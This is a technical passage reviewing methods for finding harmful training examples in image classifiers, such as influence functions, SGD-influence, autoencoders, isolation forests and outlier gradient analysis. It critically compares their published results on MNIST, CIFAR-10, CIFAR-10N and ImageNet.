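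For image classifiers, Basu and colleagues took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on a chosen test image, deleted each one separately and trained a little further. On MNIST, with weight decay and the test image that had the highest loss, the rank correlation between estimated and measured influence was 0.87 for Koh and Liang's small network, 0.51 for LeNet, an early convolutional network, and 0.22 for the 50-layer ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.69 for LeNet and 0.36 for ResNet-50. Weight decay did not always raise the correlation. For the 13-layer VGG13 on CIFAR-10, it was 0.63 with weight decay and 0.73 without. For test images with a typical loss, the correlations were mostly lower.

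On ImageNet the correlations were below 0.15, but the experiment could hardly have found higher ones. Training the original model for two more epochs with no image removed changed the loss on one of the two test images by 0.679. A change that large would hide the effect of deleting one image among 1.2 million. Basu and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested measuring the effect of groups of images instead.

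Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accepted that the estimates match retraining poorly and asked why. They split the mismatch into five parts:

- Retraining starts from random parameters, whereas the estimate describes a change from the trained ones.
- Damping holds the parameters near their current values.
- Training had not converged, so retraining also moves the parameters for reasons unrelated to the deleted example.
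- The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
- The solver finds only an approximate inverse-Hessian product.

Across classification, regression, image reconstruction and language tasks, the first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch. The researchers regard these three as differences between questions and only the last two as errors. The question that influence functions do answer, in their account, is what happens if the trained network forgets one example while changing as little else as possible. They call the answer the proximal Bregman response function:

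$$\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta,\theta^{s}) - \frac{1}{N}\ell(z_j;\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^{s}\|^2$$

Here $\theta^{s}$ are the trained parameters, and $D_i$ measures how far the prediction for training example $i$ has moved from its original value. The middle term raises the loss on the deleted example, and the last term is the damping.

They then compared the influence estimates with three kinds of actual result on MNIST: retraining from the original starting parameters, further training from the finished model, and the response function. The rank correlations were:

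| Network | Retraining from the start | Further training | Response function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The experiment used 20 randomly chosen deletions. With so few, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 to be distinguishable from chance, so most of the figures in the first two columns are compatible with no relationship. Random examples also tend to have tiny effects, and the differences Nguyen and colleagues measured between single runs suggest that part of the disagreement comes from noise in the retraining results. The figures in the last column are much more reliable, except for LeNet.

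The two studies also disagree about details. Basu and colleagues found that further training and retraining from scratch gave similar results, and used further training, which takes less compute, as their reference. Bae and colleagues count the difference between the two methods as one of the three main causes of mismatch. Basu and colleagues found that accuracy fell with depth, while Bae and colleagues saw no strong link between depth and any of the five parts. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues returned to the earlier experiments because the reason for the fragility was still unclear, and examined the procedures researchers use to validate influence estimates.

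Bae and colleagues' defence supports data cleansing less than it supports other uses. The response function may be enough for someone who wants to know which images a trained network relies on, but cleansing means deleting images and training again, and the correlations for retraining, in the first column, were close to zero. The scores could still be useful for cleansing if the images with extreme scores are harmful according to both the response function and retraining. This is plausible because Bae and colleagues report that the response function can find mislabelled examples. A poor correlation over 20 random images doesn't rule it out, because cleansing uses only the extremes of the ranking.

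In 2025 and 2026, much of the argument has been about which effect a score should estimate. Zhu and Cangelosi still list non-convex networks as an open challenge. Mlodozeniec and colleagues, whose target is the whole distribution of possible models, report that differentiating through the training run, as SGD-influence does, tends to work better than influence functions but costs more. A 2026 paper puts the problem in its title: *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*

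In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the accuracy of an efficient version of SGD-influence on networks trained with AdamW, a common alternative to SGD that keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. They compared the influence estimates with the exact effect of removing an example from a single step and rerunning the rest of the training. On MNIST, with a learning rate of 0.001, the rank correlation was 0.075 for a plain network and 0.015 for a convolutional one. At 0.00001, the correlations rose to 0.715 and 0.526. A corrected method that follows AdamW's actual updates did better in every case, reaching 0.786 and 0.791 at the lowest rate, but only 0.205 and 0.090 at the highest.

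These figures don't apply directly to Hara and colleagues' experiments, which used plain SGD. The efficient version also replaces each batch's Hessian with a matrix built from gradients, which takes less computation but may add errors that the original method avoids. The pattern is still informative. Even with the right optimiser, the error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left after the example's appearance, and the corrected scores were almost perfect for examples that appeared just before the end. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the straight-line approximation, whose small errors build up from step to step. This may explain why retracing only the last epoch worsened Hara and colleagues' results so little, since the steps they left out were the ones whose effects the method estimates worst.

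## Scoring examples by how unusual they are

Outlier detectors score an example only by how much it differs from the rest. Unlike validation influence, they need no validation loss, and some need no classifier either. They take little compute and are easy to apply, but using them to find harmful examples relies on the assumption that unusual examples do harm.

### Autoencoders and reconstruction error

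An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to copy its input through a bottleneck. The encoder $g$ compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder $h$ rebuilds the image from that list. The outlier score of an image $x$ is its squared reconstruction error:

$$a(x)=\|x-h(g(x))\|^2$$

Training minimises the same reconstruction error over many images. The bottleneck has room only for patterns that many images share, so the network should reconstruct common kinds of image well and unusual ones badly.

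*An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) demonstrates this on MNIST with an autoencoder that compresses each image's 784 pixels into a bottleneck of 64 numbers. After training on the 60,000 training digits, the network rebuilt the 10,000 test digits and one picture of a shoe. The shoe had the highest error, 0.062. The next highest, 0.022, belonged to a digit that could be a 4 or an unfinished 9. With a bottleneck of only eight numbers, the network rebuilt a 4 as a 9. If the bottleneck is too wide, a network could learn to copy any input, so unusual images would no longer stand out.

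Cleaning a training set is harder than finding the shoe, because the autoencoder may be trained on the suspect images. The method then works only if there are too few of them to affect the training. The same tutorial suggests averaging the errors of several models, because different architectures may pick out different images.

An unusual image can still have a low reconstruction error. Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove this for linear autoencoders in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*. These networks project every input onto a flat surface, so a point already on that surface comes back unchanged, however far it is from the training data. In the four-point example, (10,10) is on the line through (1,1) and (2,2), so an autoencoder that had learned that line would give it an error of zero.

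Non-linear networks can fail in the same way. Bouman and Heskes trained one on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7, then searched for an image that it would reconstruct too well. They found one that resembled none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. The failure depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, and the image was artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real damaged photograph would go undetected. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) still describes the assumption behind the score as not generally reliable.

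### Isolation forests

An isolation forest splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate each example from the others. An example far from the rest takes only a few splits to separate.

1. Draw a random subsample of the examples.
2. Pick a feature at random and a random threshold between its smallest and largest values, and split the subsample there.
3. Split each part again in the same way until every example is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit.
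4. Grow many such trees from new subsamples, and average the number of splits on the way to each example. This is its mean path length, $E[h(x)]$.

The score puts path lengths on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$s(x)=2^{-E[h(x)]/c(n)},\qquad c(n)=2H_{n-1}-\frac{2(n-1)}{n},\qquad H_m=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m$$

Here $n$ is the subsample size, and $c(n)$ is the average path length in a random tree of that size. The original method used subsamples of 256, for which $c$ is about 10.2. An example with a mean path of 5 then scores 0.71, one with a mean path of 10.2 scores 0.5, and one with a mean path of 15 scores 0.36. *Isolation Mondrian Forest for Batch and Online Anomaly Detection* (2020) suggests 0.5 as a possible threshold. Deleting every example that scores above 0.5 could discard a large part of a training set, so in cleansing the removal budget usually sets the cut-off instead.

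For data with a single feature, no simulation is necessary. Szalai and Horváth (2026), in *RIFT*, restate an exact formula for the mean path length in an unlimited number of full-depth trees, each grown on the whole sample:

$$\bar h(x_i)=\sum_{k\neq i}\frac{d_k}{\ell_k}$$

For every point $k$ other than $i$, $\ell_k$ is the distance from $k$ to $i$, and $d_k$ is the distance from $k$ to its neighbour on the side facing $i$. The inputs in the four-point example are 1, 2, 2 and 10. The mean path lengths are $1+8/9=1.89$ for input 1, $1+1=2$ for input 2, and $1+1/9=1.11$ for input 10. The forest therefore marks (10,10) as the outlier because it has the shortest mean path, although the autoencoder would rebuild this point perfectly.

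Unusual images may also look normal if many of them share the same fault, because together they form a dense cluster. Szalai and Horváth call this the masking effect. Using small subsamples reduces it, because each contains only a few members of the cluster.

Other detectors use different definitions of unusual. A one-class SVM learns a boundary around most of the data and flags points outside it. The local outlier factor compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours.

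### Pixels, features or gradients

These detectors accept any list of numbers, and the choice of list largely determines which examples look unusual. If the numbers are pixel values, background and brightness count as much as the object. Hara and colleagues ran their autoencoder on pixels, and it tended to pick images with noisy or vivid backgrounds. They ran their isolation forest on learned features, the values that a late layer of the trained classifier computes for each image. Two cars of different colours may have similar features even when their pixels differ greatly. The spectral signatures method, a defence against poisoned examples, also looks for outliers among learned features.

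Neither of these detectors receives an example's own label. In the four-point example, (2,2) and (2,4) have the same input, so a detector that uses only inputs must give them the same score, even though one of them is mislabeled.

Learned features depend indirectly on the labels, but this can hide a labelling error instead of exposing it. Feldman and Zhang trained new final layers on random subsets of CIFAR-100, using fixed features that a network had learned from the whole training set. With these models, 38 training images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network on each subset. They attribute the difference to the network having already placed the memorised images near others with the same label. If a network has memorised a cat mislabelled as a dog, the image may therefore lie among the dogs, where an outlier detector would not flag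 it.

Gradients include the label directly. Suppose a classifier's last layer turns the features $r$ into class probabilities $p$, and let $y$ be the label written as a list with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for that layer's weights is

$$\nabla_W\ell=(p-y)\,r^\top,\qquad \|\nabla_W\ell\|=\|p-y\|\,\|r\|$$

If a two-class network gives a photograph a 90% probability of being a cat, $\|p-y\|$ is 0.14 with the label "cat" and 1.27 with the label "dog". The wrong label makes the gradient nine times as long and reverses its direction, but it doesn't change the pixels or features.

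This signal can be missing both early and late in training. Before training, a ten-class network gives each class a probability of roughly 0.1, so $\|p-y\|$ is about 0.95 for every image, and most of the variation in gradient length comes from $r$. This may help explain why *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023) failed to reproduce gradient length at initialisation as a useful score. The paper compared that score with the input norm, which depends only on the pixels. Late in training, a network that has memorised the wrong label "dog" may give it a probability of 99%, and $\|p-y\|$ falls to 0.014. Gradients are most likely to reveal a wrong label after the network has learned the general pattern but before it has memorised the mislabelled image.

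### Outlier gradient analysis

Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, search for harmful examples by running an outlier detector on gradients. They start from the influence formula, $\langle s,\nabla\ell(z_j;\hat\theta)\rangle/N$, in which $s$ combines the validation gradient with the inverse Hessian. Since $s$ is the same for every training example, harmful and helpful examples differ in this formula only in their own gradients. They also observe that, in a converged model, most training examples help and a small minority do harm. They hypothesize that some outlier detector can find this minority from the gradients alone, which would make the Hessian unnecessary.

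The algorithm is short:

1. Train the classifier and compute the gradient of each training example's loss at the final parameters, usually for the last layer only.
2. Run an outlier detector on these gradients and mark as many examples as the removal budget allows.
3. Delete the marked examples and retrain.

Chhabra and colleagues tried three detectors, none of which uses a validation set. One is an isolation forest. The other two flag the examples with the largest gradients, measured by the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of the entries) or the L2 norm (the Euclidean length).

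This argument is incomplete because, although only the gradient varies between examples, $s$ determines which gradient directions are harmful. In the influence formula, a flat boundary through zero separates the gradients of harmful examples from those of helpful ones, whatever their length. A detector that doesn't use $s$ will mark extreme gradients on both sides. The hypothesis is also only that a suitable detector exists, so the failure of a particular detector could not refute it.

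It is also not certain that harmful examples are a minority. Chhabra and colleagues consider this clear because the training loss is an average over all examples. But at a minimum of that loss, the training gradients add up to zero, and so do the estimated validation influences. The estimated harm and help therefore balance exactly, which could happen with a few very harmful examples and many slightly helpful ones, or with equal numbers of each.

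The four-point example shows how this scoring can fail. At the fitted slope, the gradients of (1,1), (2,2), (10,10) and (2,4) are 0.04, 0.15, 3.67 and −3.85. The mislabelled point (2,4) stands out almost as much as (10,10), which keeps the fitted slope close to 1. Their gradients differ mainly in sign, and the validation point is needed to determine which sign is harmful.

Real images present the same difficulty. Feldman and Zhang looked at the images with high memorisation scores and found a mixture of atypical and mislabelled ones. According to the theory they were testing, useful rare examples can be statistically indistinguishable from errors, especially if each is the only one of its kind. Of the 888 CIFAR-100 test images that depended strongly on particular training images, 774 depended strongly on only one.

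In Chhabra and colleagues' test on artificial data, detecting wrong labels more accurately did not always improve the model more. They trained a small network on 250 points in two interlocking half-moons, with 20 labels flipped, and tested it on 100 points. A detector that marked nothing as mislabelled would have classified 92% of the training points correctly. Marking the points with the longest gradients classified 98% correctly, but removing those points lowered test accuracy from 90% to 87%. The isolation forest classified 96% correctly and raised test accuracy to 96%. Most of the influence methods classified 82% correctly and gave a test accuracy of 90% or 91%.

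### Gradient length as self-influence

Ranking examples by gradient length is also an influence method. Write $g_j$ for the gradient of example $j$. If the identity matrix replaces the Hessian in the formula for self-influence, then

$$\frac1N\,g_j^\top H^{-1}g_j\quad\text{becomes}\quad\frac1N\,\|g_j\|^2$$

Squaring gradient lengths doesn't change their order, so the L2 variant ranks examples the same way as self-influence without curvature. TracIn's self-influence with a single checkpoint also gives this ranking, and heavy damping moves the Koh and Liang version towards it. The L2 variant is still a kind of outlier detection, because the average gradient is zero at a minimum of the training loss, so the length of an example's gradient is its distance from the average.

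The two families of methods therefore meet here, and the L2 variant shares self-influence's inability to separate helpful examples from harmful ones.

Research on shrinking training sets uses almost the same score as outlier gradient analysis, but keeps the high-scoring examples instead of deleting them. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) scores CIFAR-10 images by gradient length and by the prediction error $\|p-y\|$. Typical views of each class score lowest, and images that are blurred, taken from strange angles or set against unexpected backgrounds score highest. According to *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025), the method averages the scores over several early training runs and keeps the highest-scoring examples.

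Whether to keep or remove examples with long gradients depends on the data. Most of CIFAR-10's original labels are correct, so a long gradient usually belongs to a difficult but valid picture. In a dataset with many wrong labels, it is more likely to belong to a mislabeled one. A user cannot tell from the score which situation applies.

### Results with human labelling errors

The main experiments used CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which contain the images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with labels from paid annotators. CIFAR-10N has three versions. "Aggregate" uses the majority vote of three annotators, "Random" uses one annotator's label, and "Worst" uses a wrong label if any annotator gave one. Each training set has 50,000 images, and the 10,000 test images have correct labels. Chhabra and colleagues started from a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet, removed 5% of the training images according to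 each score, and repeated each experiment five times.

The table gives mean test accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over the five runs. LiSSA is the stochastic solver for the Koh and Liang estimate, and DataInf is a faster approximation that swaps the order of averaging and matrix inversion.

| Method | Aggregate (9% wrong) | Random (17% wrong) | Worst (40% wrong) | CIFAR-100N (40% wrong) |
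|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 90.87 ± 0.23 | 89.17 ± 0.31 | 82.27 ± 0.37 | 57.36 ± 0.43 |
| TracIn, last checkpoint | 91.47 ± 0.21 | 89.98 ± 0.20 | 83.38 ± 0.58 | 60.73 ± 0.38 |
| Influence, LiSSA | 91.49 ± 0.34 | 90.05 ± 0.31 | 83.38 ± 0.58 | 60.48 ± 0.29 |
| Influence, DataInf | 91.46 ± 0.17 | 90.05 ± 0.38 | 83.40 ± 0.56 | 60.70 ± 0.31 |
| Self-influence, LiSSA | 92.07 ± 0.15 | 89.58 ± 0.11 | 83.01 ± 0.34 | 59.48 ± 0.43 |
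| Self-influence, DataInf | 91.41 ± 0.17 | 89.81 ± 0.37 | 83.15 ± 0.22 | 60.56 ± 0.28 |
| Outlier gradient, L1 | 91.86 ± 0.14 | **90.66 ± 0.33** | **84.20 ± 0.19** | 60.32 ± 0.42 |
| Outlier gradient, L2 | **92.21 ± 0.14** | 90.25 ± 0.22 | 82.99 ± 0.54 | **61.40 ± 0.22** |
| Outlier gradient, isolation forest | 91.36 ± 0.09 | 90.20 ± 0.07 | 83.72 ± 0.18 | 60.99 ± 0.27 |

An outlier gradient method has the highest accuracy in every column, 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points above no removal. The lead over the best influence method is only 0.14 points in the Aggregate column, which could easily be chance with five runs. In the other three columns, it is 0.6 to 0.8 points, or about three standard errors.

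However, the best variant changes from column to column. L2 is best on Aggregate and CIFAR-100N but scores lowest of all the removal methods in the table on Worst. A user without a clean test set would not know which variant to choose, so the best figure in each column is better than that user could expect. The isolation forest is the most consistent of the three. It beats all five influence methods in three columns but does worse than all of them on Aggregate.

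The comparison also handicaps some of the influence methods. To give every method the same information, Chhabra and colleagues computed influence from the training set alone, using the average training gradient in place of the average validation gradient. This average is zero at a minimum of the training loss, so every example has zero influence there. A real network stops short of the minimum, which leaves a small gradient, but the resulting ranking reflects unfinished training instead of performance on held-out images. This problem affects the TracIn row and the two ordinary influence rows, but not the self-influence rows.

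The main table has no row for random removal. This omission matters most for CIFAR-100N, where every removal method gained at least 2.1 points and the best gained 4.0, so about half of the largest gain is common to all of them. Random removal would show whether that common part depends on which images are removed. Some indirect evidence suggests that it does. Removing images according to GEX, another influence method, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10N Worst from 82.27% to 80.30%, so removal doesn't automatically help on that dataset.

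The budget of 5% of the training set also limits what cleansing could achieve. It allows 2,500 images to be removed, while Worst contains about 20,100 wrong labels. Even a perfect detector could remove only an eighth of them, reducing the noise rate from 40.2% to 37.1%. On Aggregate, it could remove just over half of the errors with the same budget. At 40% noise, the budget is too small to clean the dataset, so the experiment tests whether a method can find some especially damaging examples.

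### Other budgets, other winners

Chhabra and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10N experiments with budgets from 2.5% to 12.5%. The next table compares the best of the five influence methods with the best of the three outlier gradient methods at each budget.

| Removed | Aggregate, influence | Aggregate, outlier | Random, influence | Random, outlier | Worst, influence | Worst, outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
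| 2.5% | **92.34** | 92.10 | **90.77** | 90.72 | **84.51** | 84.48 |
| 5% | 92.07 | **92.21** | 90.05 | **90.66** | 83.40 | **84.20** |
| 7.5% | 92.17 | **92.70** | **91.09** | 90.63 | **84.25** | 84.22 |
| 10% | 92.27 | **92.63** | **90.88** | 90.50 | 84.12 | **84.44** |
| 12.5% | 92.07 | **92.78** | 90.96 | **91.21** | **84.49** | 84.43 |

Outlier gradients do better in eight of the fifteen comparisons and influence scores in seven, though influence has more methods to choose from. The L2 variant is clearly ahead on Aggregate at budgets of 7.5% and above. Neither family is consistently ahead on Random or Worst. The paper says L2 has the highest accuracy on Worst, 84.48% at a budget of 2.5%, but LiSSA reached 84.51% at the same budget.

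The main table uses a budget of 5%, which happens to favour the outlier methods. TracIn, LiSSA and DataInf were each run on three versions of CIFAR-10N, and in eight of these nine combinations accuracy was lowest at 5%. There is no obvious reason why removing 5% should be worse than removing either 2.5% or 7.5%, since each larger set contains the smaller one. The likely explanation is chance variation between runs, which would make the lead at 5% less convincing. Chhabra and colleagues also chose 5% after comparing test accuracies, so they reported results on the same test set they had used to help choose the budget. They acknowledge that choosing the budget is an unsolved problem for outlier detection in general.

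The paper's other experiments show that the method is fast and useful more clearly than they show that it is better than influence scores. With the smaller ResNet-18, outlier gradient removal raised accuracy by 0.4 to 3.4 points on the same four datasets. Another experiment used 50 ImageNet images from each of 1,000 classes, with 40% of the labels flipped. Accuracy was 49.2% without removal, 50.3% with the isolation forest, 51.2% with L2 and 51.5% with L1. DataInf also reached 51.5%, but took 182 seconds, compared with 45 for L1. TracIn took 24 seconds and reached 51.0%. The paper gives no standard deviations for this experiment, so the differences between methods may not mean much.

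On the Aggregate labels, computing the L2 score took 0.55 seconds, compared with 23.75 for LiSSA and 0.30 for TracIn. The L2 score and TracIn both leave out the Hessian, so that omission accounts for most of the speedup over LiSSA.

Chhabra and colleagues also tested a version of their method that uses held-out examples, which the basic method lacks. For census data in which the training and test examples came from different years or places, they replaced the isolation forest with a one-class SVM that treated a training example as unusual if its gradient differed from those of the held-out examples. This version had the highest accuracy of any method when the place changed (80.6%) and when both place and year changed (78.4%), but two self-influence methods did slightly better when only the year changed. Because the held-out examples came from the test set, these figures don't measure performance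 on new data. A separate validation set could avoid this problem, but the method would then need the same kind of data as validation influence.

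## Influence, outlier and random removal compared on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10N experiments started from labels with known errors, and their main table had no random control. Hara and colleagues had already compared influence scores, outlier detectors and random removal in 2019, using MNIST and CIFAR-10 without added errors. Most labels in both datasets are correct, so a method could improve the classifier only by finding harmful images in ordinary benchmark data.

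### Six ways of choosing images

The classifier was a convolutional network, which scans an image with small learned filters. It trained for 20 epochs in batches of 64, with a fixed learning rate of 0.05, on 50,000 digits or 40,000 photographs. Hara and colleagues then ranked the training images in six ways:

| Method | Basis of the ranking | Use of the 10,000 validation images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD-influence | Estimated effect on validation loss, retracing all 20 epochs | Images and labels |
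| One-epoch SGD-influence | The same, retracing only the last epoch | Images and labels |
| Koh and Liang | Inverse-Hessian estimate at the final parameters | Images and labels |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding the pixels | Images only |
| Isolation forest | Ease of isolating the image's learned features | Images only |
| Random | Chance | None |

The researchers fitted both outlier detectors on the validation images, which they treated as a "healthy" reference set. They trained the autoencoder to reconstruct these images, with the same random shifts and flips used to train the classifier, and scored each training image by its reconstruction error. They fitted the isolation forest to the validation images' learned features, using the software's default settings, and then used it to score the training images' features.

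Fitting the autoencoder on held-out images keeps it from learning to copy the suspect training images. But the validation images, though called healthy, were drawn at random from the same collection as the training images, so on average they contained the same share of odd and mislabelled pictures.

Hara and colleagues computed the Koh and Liang estimate with very few solver steps. To find the vector $s$ that combines the validation gradient with the inverse Hessian, they ran SGD with momentum for two epochs in batches of 1,000, which is 100 steps on MNIST and 80 on CIFAR-10. With their learning rate of 0.005 and momentum of 0.9, a solver that starts from zero would multiply the gradient's component along a direction with curvature 0.01 by roughly 4 in that time, while the exact inverse would multiply it by 100. Stopping so early acts like heavy damping, so the ranking was probably close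 to a plain comparison of gradients. A weak result for this baseline is therefore little evidence against influence functions computed with a better solver.

For each ranking, Hara and colleagues removed the top-ranked images from the training set, retrained the network and counted its errors on the 10,000 test images. They varied the number removed from one to 10,000, which is 20% of the MNIST training set or 25% of the CIFAR-10 training set. They repeated this for each of the 30 random splits.

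### Error rates after removal

Only the influence methods produced statistically significant improvements. Hara and colleagues compared error rates before and after removal using a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, at the usual 0.05 level. Random removal, the autoencoder and the isolation forest produced no significant improvement at any number of removed examples tested. The Koh and Liang estimate reached significance, but both versions of SGD-influence did better.

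Both full SGD-influence and the one-epoch version lowered the error significantly on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for budgets of 10 to 100 images. The paper also reports significant results for budgets up to 1,000, but it is ambiguous about where they apply. The grammar suggests that this wider range applies to full SGD-influence on both datasets, but it could instead apply to both versions on MNIST.

The error fell in 25 of the 30 MNIST runs and 26 of the 30 CIFAR-10 runs when 100 images were removed by SGD-influence. If the runs were independent and the error had a 50% chance of falling in each, it would fall in 25 or more of 30 runs about once in 6,000 experiments, and in 26 or more about once in 34,000.

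The gains were small in absolute terms. The main plots show average error on a scale from 0.7% to 1.1% for MNIST and from 15% to 19% for CIFAR-10. The full height of the plot represents 40 of the 10,000 test digits for MNIST and 400 photographs for CIFAR-10. An improvement of a tenth of a percentage point on MNIST means ten more digits classified correctly.

When a reviewer asked about overfitting, Hara and colleagues replied that SGD-influence assumes only one image is missing, so it ignores interactions between deleted images, such as the one in the four-point example. Such scores become less reliable as more images are deleted.

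### Which images each method chose

Deleting the autoencoder's choices did not help, even though their noisy or vivid backgrounds make them look like natural candidates for deletion. SGD-influence chose images with confusing shapes or backgrounds, which stand out less. Hara and colleagues say that some of the digits it ranked near the top were too odd for people to label with confidence. They argue for deleting such images instead of relabeling them, because nobody can supply a correct label.

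Both methods therefore chose unusual images, but in different ways. A bright red background makes a photograph hard to reconstruct from a short list of numbers, but it doesn't necessarily make a truck look like a car. A digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 may consist of ordinary strokes, and its label can still push the boundary between the two classes in the wrong direction. This explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is informal, because Hara and colleagues looked at the top 20 images for each dataset without having anyone rate them blind to the method that had chosen them.

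### Removal from the last epoch only

For the main plots, Hara and colleagues trained on all the images for 19 epochs and left out the selected ones only in the 20th, so the plots do not show what happens when those images are left out of training entirely. The CIFAR-10 network uses each of its 40,000 photographs once per epoch, or 800,000 uses over 20 epochs. Leaving 100 images out of the last epoch removes 100 of those uses, whereas leaving them out of all 20 removes 2,000.

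The one-epoch version's score for an image depends partly on when the image appeared in the last epoch. In a direction with curvature 0.1, the effect of an image in the first batch of that epoch shrinks to about 4% by the end of training, while the effect of an image in the last batch does not shrink. Two copies of the same image could therefore get very different scores. Retraining with an image left out of only the last epoch favours this ranking, because the image's position in that epoch also determines how much leaving it out changes the model. A practitioner deciding whether an image belongs in the dataset needs to know what happens when it is left out of every epoch.

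Hara and colleagues also ran that test, leaving the selected images out of all 20 epochs. In the appendix to their preprint, they report that with either kind of retraining, both versions of SGD-influence lowered the error, while outlier and random removal brought no significant gain. They don't give separate significance ranges for full retraining or say which kind of retraining produced the counts of 25 and 26 improved runs. The full-retraining result therefore supports the direction of the effect, but the published numbers don't establish its size.

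Even full retraining used the same starting parameters and batches as the original run. The experiment therefore tested the scores on the run that produced them, and some of the images scored as harmful might be harmless in a run with different starting parameters or batches.

Deleting images from a batch can also make the training steps smaller, because the counterfactual run is defined to still divide by the original batch size. A batch of 64 with 16 images missing gives a step about a quarter smaller on average. At a fixed learning rate, smaller steps near the end of training can lower the error even if the removed images were not harmful. Random removal controls for much of this effect but not all of it, because omitting an image with a large gradient changes a step more than omitting a typical one.

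### How strong the evidence is

The odds of one in 6,000 and one in 34,000 overstate the evidence, because the 30 runs were not independent. Two random splits share on average five sixths of their training digits on MNIST and four fifths of their training photographs on CIFAR-10. Every run also used the same test images. If removal corrects the same dozen ambiguous test digits in most runs, the gain will look very consistent but may not carry over to new digits. The repetitions show that the gain persists when the training data changes, but they provide much less evidence about other test data.

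Hara and colleagues also tested six methods on two datasets at a range of budgets, and they do not mention correcting for multiple tests. With so many tests, a few would probably pass by luck. Luck is a poor explanation for passing at every budget from 10 to 100 images on both datasets, although those tests overlap heavily because the 100 deleted images include the 10 deleted at the smallest of those budgets.

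Each reported test compares one method with no removal. Influence removal passed and random removal did not, but the difference between them could still be tiny, since one method can narrowly pass while another narrowly fails. A direct test of influence removal against random removal, paired by run, would have better shown whether they differ.

The influence methods also had information that the outlier detectors lacked. For small movements, the predicted effects of separate deletions add up, so deleting a set $R$ of training images changes the validation loss by approximately

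$$L_{\text{val}}(\theta_{-R})-L_{\text{val}}(\theta)\approx\sum_{j\in R}\langle v,\ \theta_{-j}-\theta\rangle$$

Deleting the images with the most negative scores should therefore lower the validation loss more than deleting any other set of the same size. In effect, this indirectly trains the classifier on 10,000 extra labelled images. The improvement on the test images is real, because they were not used to choose which images to delete. But the autoencoder and the isolation forest used no validation labels, so some of the advantage of influence removal may come from those labels.

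Adding the validation images to the training set would have been a useful extra control. On CIFAR-10, this would give the network 25% more training images. If that lowered the error more than deleting 100 images did, a user with no other need for a validation set would do better to train on it.

The experiment also tested only one outlier detector on pixels and one on learned features, so its results don't apply to detectors that use gradients. The classifier was fairly weak, with an error of 15% to 19% on CIFAR-10. The pretrained ResNet-34 in the outlier gradient experiments had an error of about 9%, even after training on labels of which 9% were wrong. It is an open question whether deleting 100 photographs would help a stronger network.

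### The reviewers' doubts

Reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper by Hara and colleagues, disagreed about the paper's practical value. One thought the experiments clearly demonstrated an advantage over the other cleansing methods. Another wrote that the results were not yet very useful in practice, but raised the score after the researchers explained how a user could choose how many images to delete. A third asked for more datasets, doubted that the baselines were the right ones, and still leaned towards rejection after reading the reply.

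In that reply, Hara and colleagues said they had left out one competing method because it corrects labels instead of deleting examples, and another because it compares every training example with every validation example, which takes too much computation. Neither reason applies to the baseline the comparison most needed, a better-tuned version of the Koh and Liang estimate. According to the conference's overall assessment of the paper, the reviewers found the theory solid and the cleansing method promising, although two of the four had criticised the theorems.

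The reviewer who leaned towards rejection also objected that nobody had inspected the suggested images, although the submitted version proposed that non-experts could do so. The reviewer doubted that they could, and wrote of the listed CIFAR-10 photographs, "I would have no idea which to remove."

Hara and colleagues answered that their method is automatic and needs no user, and they describe it that way in the published version. The change made the description accurate but left open whether human inspection would help. An inspector might keep rare images that the model needs, but might also keep the confusing images whose deletion lowered the error, since many of them have nothing obviously wrong with them.

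### A cheaper version of the experiment

In *Data Cleansing for Deep Neural Networks with Storage-efficient Approximation of Influence Functions*, Suzuki, Kobayashi and Narihira (2021) repeated part of the comparison with much less storage. They saved only the final parameters, rather than the parameters at every step of the last epoch. Their algorithm still goes backwards through the batches of the last epoch, but it computes every gradient and every Hessian product at the final parameters. The approximation is reasonable if the parameters move little during that epoch.

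The network had six convolutional layers, and one copy of its parameters took up 1.236 megabytes. The one-epoch method stores a copy at each step of the last epoch. With 50,000 MNIST digits in batches of 32, an epoch has 1,563 steps, so the method stores 1.932 gigabytes, whereas storing all 20 epochs would take 38.64 gigabytes. With 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, an epoch has 1,250 steps, so the method stores 1.545 gigabytes.

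Suzuki and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, with new random seeds and new splits. Removing images with their method raised accuracy on both datasets, at every batch size they tried from 32 to 256. Random removal produced no significant improvement. The original one-epoch scores gave results similar to their method's, which suggests that tracking the parameters through the last epoch does little to improve the choice of images. They did not test any outlier detectors, so their results compare influence only with random removal.

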